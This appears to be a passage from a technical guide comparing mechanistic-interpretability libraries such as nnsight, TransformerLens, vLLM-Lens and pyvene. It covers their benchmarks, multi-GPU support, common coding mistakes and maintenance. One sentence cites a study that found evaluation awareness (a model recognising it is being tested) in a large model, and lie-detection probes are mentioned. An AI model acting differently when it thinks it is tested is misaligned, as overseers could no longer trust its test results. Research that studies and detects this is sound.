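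The hardware is part of Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the service to education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, so a researcher in Europe with an American co-author can apply. Users create an account through CILogon, a login service for universities. Elsewhere NDIF describes its models as open for public use, while lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation of a separate library that uses NDIF, describes access as limited to users based in the US. The rule in *The Fabric* is the best guide because it comes from NDIF and is more specific.

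nnsight itself has no such restriction. NDIF also publishes its server code, so a university or company can run the same service on its own GPUs. Neither option gives access to closed models such as Claude, since the company that owns the weights would have to run the server.

### Keeping users' experiments separate

When several people share one copy of a model, an edit by one user must not affect anyone else's results. The server also has to stop users from reading each other's data or damaging the system.

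Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued in 2024 that intervention graphs made it safe for users to share a model. NDIF combined a user's graph with the model's computation for one run, without permanently changing the model, and users could work only with a copy of its parameters. The paper contrasted this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system for studying large models on a remote cluster. Garçon let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive for a large model.

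This argument no longer works as it stands, because nnsight now sends Python code too. Unlike a graph made only of tensor operations, Python code can open files on the server or start other programs unless the server prevents it. NDIF's safety therefore depends on how the server restricts the code it receives. *The Fabric* explains that many users can share a preloaded model at the same time, but it doesn't describe these restrictions. They may well be adequate, but a researcher with confidential prompts should ask NDIF about its current protections or run a private server rather than rely on the 2024 argument.

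### Faster generation with vLLM

The libraries in the 2024 benchmark ran a single batch through the model. Many experiments instead require long answers to thousands of prompts, for example to test whether a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can detect when a model is lying. Researchers usually generate large amounts of text with vLLM, an inference engine that manages memory more efficiently than the Hugging Face library and adds new requests to the running batch as others finish.

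nnsight includes a wrapper for vLLM. vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a narrower set of operations and concentrates on speed. Users ask for activations, or supply a vector to add to them, along with an ordinary generation request. Since vLLM mixes tokens from different requests in one batch, the plugin has to keep track of which rows belong to which request. It can then steer one answer, by adding a vector to its activations, while it only records activations for another. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents a similar plugin from IBM, in which a configuration file specifies what to read or change.

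The April 2026 announcement post *vLLM-Lens* includes a benchmark in which each library generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B on one GPU and extracted the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without extraction.

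By these figures, nnsight on vLLM was slower than plain Hugging Face code, even though vLLM is a much faster engine. The vLLM-Lens developers attribute most of this to problems that the nnsight team was already fixing, and to the smaller batches they had to use with nnsight to avoid running out of memory. In their tests, an unreleased nnsight version with the fixes was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. The factor of 10.6 is therefore a poor guide to the speed of later nnsight versions. None of these measurements covers nnsight 0.7 or 0.8, so anyone choosing between 0.8.4 and vLLM-Lens for speed would need to time both on a sample of the actual task.

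The TransformerLens result also needs careful interpretation. The post doesn't give the version or say whether the test used HookedTransformer or TransformerBridge. For the libraries that don't use vLLM, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fitted in memory, so a library that could fit 250 prompts would have run with only 128. A better batch size could have narrowed the gap, though probably not closed it.

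The developers acknowledge that they ran the benchmark on the computing cluster for which they had optimised vLLM-Lens. They also left out nnsight's remote execution. But they expect vLLM-Lens's advantage to be larger in realistic audits, where some prompts need steering, some need probes and some need only text, because it can handle all of these in one batch.

vLLM has its own versions of the model code, so using it brings back the question of whether two implementations agree. A researcher who trains a probe on Hugging Face activations should check it on a few prompts before using it with vLLM.

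### Using several GPUs

The simplest way to fit a large model on several GPUs is to put different layers on each. TransformerLens could do this in version 2. When version 3.0 came out, Larson listed the `n_devices` option among the features missing from TransformerBridge and planned to add multi-GPU loading within three months. The API reference for the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge` module now includes `n_devices`. The migration guide still lists it as removed, but that appears to be out of date. Users of an early 3.x release may need to upgrade to use it.

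With `n_devices=4`, TransformerLens uses the Hugging Face library to distribute the layers evenly over four GPUs, according to its *transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu module*. Users can also specify where each part of the model goes or how much memory to use on each GPU. nnsight, baukit and pyvene can work with models that the Hugging Face library has split in the same way.

The number format affects how many GPUs a model needs. TransformerBridge loads weights as 32-bit numbers by default, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 280 gigabytes and needs four 80-gigabyte GPUs. In 16-bit format, the weights fit on two, with a little room left for activations. The bridge also accepts a model that the user has already loaded in a more compressed format.

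Splitting a model by layer saves memory on each GPU but doesn't make a single batch run faster, because each GPU has to wait for the one before it and only one works at a time. Pipeline parallelism splits the model the same way but sends several batches through in succession, so the GPUs can work on different batches at once.

Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer across GPUs, which makes interventions harder. With four GPUs, each holds 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama-3.1-8B's MLPs. The three neurons from the earlier example are on three different GPUs, and neuron 5490 is at position 1906 on the second. An ordinary hook that looks for position 5490 on any one GPU will fail. The library has to translate the positions or recombine the neurons from all four GPUs before intervening.

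The GPUs add up their partial results after each attention block and MLP, so each GPU ends up with a complete copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens can therefore read the residual stream from one GPU, but must apply any change on all of them to keep the copies the same.

vLLM-Lens supports both kinds of parallelism, within one machine and across several. Its developers demonstrated this by running three lie-detection probes on 371 examples, using machines with four H100s each:

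| Model | Parameters (billions) | Machines | GPUs used | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 5 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi-K2.5 would take about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, too much for one of these machines. Studying such models matters because some behaviour may not appear in smaller ones. *vLLM-Lens* cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) in Kimi-K2.5 but not in smaller models.

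The table shows these experiments are practical but doesn't compare libraries. The developers tried to include nnsight on vLLM, but it ran out of memory with more than 100 examples, even on small models. According to *vLLM-Lens*, nnsight's vLLM version had recently gained tensor parallelism but still lacked pipeline parallelism.

vLLM-Lens achieves this scale by giving access only to the residual stream. It cannot make the three-neuron edit or read attention weights unless someone adds the necessary hooks to its source code. The project description for vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 suggests that coding agents can do this fairly easily, and recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to users who want more flexibility from the start.

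## Ease of use and how researchers choose

nnsight has little syntax of its own to learn, because the code in a trace is ordinary PyTorch. Most mistakes come from forgetting that this code runs alongside the model and has to keep pace with it. TransformerLens has more names to learn but fewer traps of this kind. The main difficulty for its users at present is moving older code to version 3.

### Common mistakes in nnsight

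Code in an nnsight trace has to follow the model's order of computation, so a run fails if it reads layer 2 before layer 1. NDIF's guide *NNsight Best Practices* applies the same rule within a layer, where the attention output has to be read before the MLP output. Gradients have to be read in reverse order, since the backward pass starts at the logits. To get the gradient at layer 1, a researcher has to read that layer's output before the logits, keep it in a variable, and ask for the variable's gradient during the backward pass, when the layer's output can no longer be read.

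Some analyses need to go back to an earlier layer. According to NNsight's guide for coding agents, the user can do this by opening another `invoke` block without a prompt. Requests in that block can start again from the first layer, and the block receives the activations for the whole batch.

Forgetting `.save()` is easy to notice, because the value is missing after the block. It is harder to notice the mistake of saving a layer's output and then setting it to zero in place, because the saved variable refers to the same tensor and also becomes zero. To keep the original value, the user has to save a copy with `.clone().save()` before making the edit.

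The most surprising failure happens when the model generates several tokens. `tracer.iter` loops over the generation steps, and the range `[:]` means all of them:

```python
# Wrong: the last line never runs
with model.generate("The truth is the", max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    states = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:]:
        states.append(model.transformer.h[6].output)
    ids = tracer.result.save()
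```

The loop doesn't stop after the fifth and last token. The worker thread waits for a sixth step, and when the model finishes without one, nnsight skips the rest of the block with a warning instead of an error. In a script, the next line that uses `ids` will fail. In a notebook where an earlier cell defined `ids`, the old value may remain, and the researcher could analyse the wrong answer.

Giving the range an end fixes this:

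```python
# Corrected: the loop ends after five steps
with model.generate("The truth is the", max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    states = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:5]:
        states.append(model.transformer.h[6].output)
    ids = tracer.result.save()
```

In the README for version 0.8.4, NDIF recommends a bounded range. But if the model ends its answer after three tokens, the worker would presumably be left waiting again. The guide for coding agents, which predates version 0.8, has a safer method for answers of unknown length. The unbounded loop goes in one `invoke` block, and the code that should follow it goes in a second block with no input. NDIF added warnings about access order and unbounded loops to the README in January 2026, with version 0.5.14, which suggests that users often ran into these problems.

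Controlling the run from inside the block can also save time. A researcher who needs only an early layer can read it and call `tracer.stop()`, so the model skips the remaining layers. NDIF estimates that this often makes such experiments two to five times as fast on large models.

Old nnsight examples also cause trouble. The December 2025 release notes open the generation loop with `with`, while the later guide uses `for`. The guide loads a language model with `LanguageModel`, but the 0.8.4 README uses `TransformersModel`. Anyone copying code from a tutorial should check which version it was written for.

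### Moving to TransformerLens 3

TransformerLens users can mostly ignore the order of computation, because `run_with_cache` returns a dictionary of activations after the run. `run_with_cache`, `run_with_hooks`, `generate` and the functions that convert text to tokens all work the same way in version 3 as before. In the simplest case, an older notebook needs only a new import and a new loading call.

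The researcher also has to decide whether to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old weight processing. Without it, the notebook still runs and produces plausible numbers, but a plot of direct logit attribution may not match the published one. The researcher should turn the processing on to reproduce an old result or to reuse a probe trained on HookedTransformer's default activations. The unprocessed default is simpler for new work that other people may repeat in nnsight. Users can also choose individual processing steps, or keep the compatibility layer and switch off all processing.

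Version 3 gives activations more uniform names. For example, the input to the first layer was called `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work, but Larson lists removing them as a possible change for version 4. Short model names such as `gpt2` now produce a warning to use the full Hugging Face name instead.

The new loader also launched without four options: `n_devices`, `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` and `n_ctx`. `n_devices` has since returned. `first_n_layers` saved memory by loading only a model's first layers, and `n_ctx` set the maximum prompt length. A new option, `hf_config_overrides`, changes the model's configuration before loading and may replace these two in some cases, but anyone who relies on them should test this before migrating.

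The TransformerLens migration guide sets no hard deadline for migrating projects that still run and don't need newer architectures. Researchers close to publishing a paper are probably safest staying on the old loader and recording the exact version.

### Learning pyvene and baukit

pyvene users have to learn a configuration format before they can make their first edit. This is a lot of work for changing three neurons once, but worthwhile if the intervention is itself the result. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, emphasise both trainable interventions and sharing the modified models. A researcher who has trained a matrix to find the directions that carry some fact can publish it through Hugging Face, and another group can then test the same directions without training its own. Stanford NLP's *pyvene* package description adds that users can combine interventions at several places,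 in parallel or in sequence, and apply them while a model generates text.

baukit has very little to learn, and little documentation. Bau's README gives a short example of `Trace` and refers users to the source code for full details. They may need it: the README's example for running statistics imports `Topk` but calls `TopK`, and adds data to a variable named `stat` that it never defines. The whole repository was only 116 kilobytes when a package index recorded its size, so reading the relevant code is realistic. Besides tracing, baukit has notebook widgets, dataset classes and tools for running batches of jobs.

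### What practitioners recommend

Many people who publicly compare these libraries have built one of them. In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who started TransformerLens and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advised new researchers to learn at least one library well. He recommended TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion parameters, especially for complex experiments or work on many models at once. For larger models he recommended nnsight, which he described as more performant, and he suggested NDIF for working with Llama's 405-billion-parameter model.

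Nanda had no obvious reason to favour nnsight, so his advice on larger models deserves some trust. But the 9-billion-parameter limit applied to the old TransformerLens. He noted at the time that an early version of TransformerLens 3 already worked well with large models, and now that version 3.0 has been released, the limit no longer holds as a general rule.

ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, uses TransformerLens for its introduction to interpretability and nnsight for its exercises on function vectors. A function vector is an activation that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to a run on a new prompt can make the model perform that task. While writing the exercises, Callum McDougall discovered that nnsight could extract the vector and insert it into other prompts in a single forward pass, and he turned this into an exercise.

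ARENA's material on indirect object identification grew out of a notebook by Nanda. Its function-vector exercises started from an NDIF notebook, with help from some of the researchers behind the original function-vector paper, which came from Bau's group. ARENA's developers didn't choose the libraries by testing them against each other, so the course is good evidence that students can learn either library but weak evidence about which is easier.

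In November 2025, Clément Dumas of École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay argued for a layer on top of nnsight, because researchers otherwise had to accept one tool's limitations or maintain separate code for different architectures. The argument is weaker now that TransformerBridge exists, but his own library, nnterp, still suits people who prefer nnsight's way of writing experiments. It also has ready-made functions for the logit lens and steering.

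vLLM-Lens's developers at the UK AI Security Institute said in April 2026 that they had found nnsight's intervention-graph approach hard to debug. They were promoting a competing tool, and their description fits nnsight's 2024 design better than the version they benchmarked, 0.6.3, so the complaint about graphs is out of date. Debugging may still be harder than in a plain script, because the code runs in another thread or, with remote execution, on another machine.

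Larson calls the old TransformerLens's single shared transformer a beautiful design in theory, but reports that requests for missing models kept accumulating. He was criticizing his own project while announcing its replacement, which may have influenced his assessment, but Dumas had made much the same criticism from outside the project. Their agreement is good evidence of HookedTransformer's weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well the new design will hold up as the number of adapters grows.

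### Maintenance

nnsight and TransformerLens are both under active development. NDIF released nnsight 0.8.4 in November 2026, and had published ten releases between late September 2025 and mid-January 2026.

Larson, a software engineer who began contributing to TransformerLens in autumn 2025, became its primary maintainer in February 2026, when his predecessor, Bryce Meyer, needed to step back. The redesign, much of which Larson credits to Meyer, came out two months later. That release and the large round of model tests in July suggest that the handover went well.

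pyvene has been quieter. PyPI, the Python package index, records fifteen releases in 2024 and two in 2025, the last of them version 0.1.8 on 26 May. That was still the current version in November 2026. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded an update to the repository in September 2025. It also attributes about 73% of pyvene's 476 indexed commits to one person, so the project may depend heavily on that developer's time. Because version 0.1.8 came out before Hugging Face Transformers 5, some users may need to install an older Transformers release alongside it.

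Bau last updated baukit's code on 22 February 2024, and a June 2026 listing, Good First Issue's *davidbau repositories*, shows the same date for what appears to be baukit. The lack of updates matters less than it would for a larger library because baukit is a thin layer over PyTorch's hooks, and a researcher can copy and repair the few functions an experiment needs.

### Support for coding agents

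Researchers increasingly ask AI coding agents to write their experiments, and agents may have learned an outdated version of a library. In January 2026, the nnsight team added a guide of about 1,800 lines for agents and a longer description of the library's internals. With version 0.8.4, users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can install nnsight instructions as a "skill", a package of guidance that the agent loads when needed. Other agents can look up the documentation through the Context7 service or read the files directly.

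These materials should help with known problems such as access order, but a researcher still has to check the results. For example, an agent that followed the January guide's faulty recipe for attention weights would save the attention output under the wrong name.

Larson's plans for TransformerLens are aimed at contributors. In April 2026 he was developing a Claude tool that drafts an architecture adapter from a model's Hugging Face architecture name, and he hopes to eventually automate the whole process. Every new adapter must pass a comparison with the original model, which would catch many of an agent's mistakes. The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, so they published an explanation of how the plugin works.

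### Choosing a library for a task

TransformerLens is most useful for studying individual attention heads. The output of an attention block is a sum over its heads,

$$\text{output} = \sum_h z_h W_O^{(h)} + b_O,$$

where $z_h$ is head $h$'s weighted average of the value vectors and $W_O^{(h)}$ is its part of the output matrix. TransformerLens provides the weights already divided by head, so a researcher can calculate each term directly.

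With nnsight, the researcher has to separate the attention heads by hand. In the smallest GPT-2, the input to the output projection has 768 numbers per token, 64 for each of 12 heads. Each head's 64 numbers correspond to 64 rows of the projection's weight matrix. Llama stores this matrix transposed, so the researcher needs columns instead. Because the matrix is square in both models, code that takes the wrong slice can run without an error, and the researcher may attribute an effect to the wrong head.

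The best library for collecting activations in bulk depends on which activations the experiment needs. vLLM-Lens covers the residual stream, and interp-engine can read and edit activations at more places in the model. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that interp-engine ran one interpretability method on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as the Hugging Face library, with the same outputs. Neuronpedia makes interp-engine, and the test didn't include vLLM-Lens.

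| Task | Suggested tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on GPT-2 | TransformerLens | Simple functions, consistent names and ARENA's introductory exercises |
| Circuit analysis by attention head | TransformerLens, with compatibility mode for direct logit attribution | Weights divided by head and access to attention patterns |
| Trained interventions | pyvene | Built-in trainable interventions that researchers can publish; check that it works with the installed Transformers version |
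| A new architecture | nnsight | No adapter needed; nnterp can add standard names if its tests pass |
| A model too large for local hardware | nnsight with NDIF | No need to load the model locally, if NDIF hosts it and the researcher is eligible; otherwise, vLLM-Lens on a rented cluster |
| High-volume activation collection | vLLM-Lens, or interp-engine for access beyond the residual stream | Both use vLLM's fast generation |
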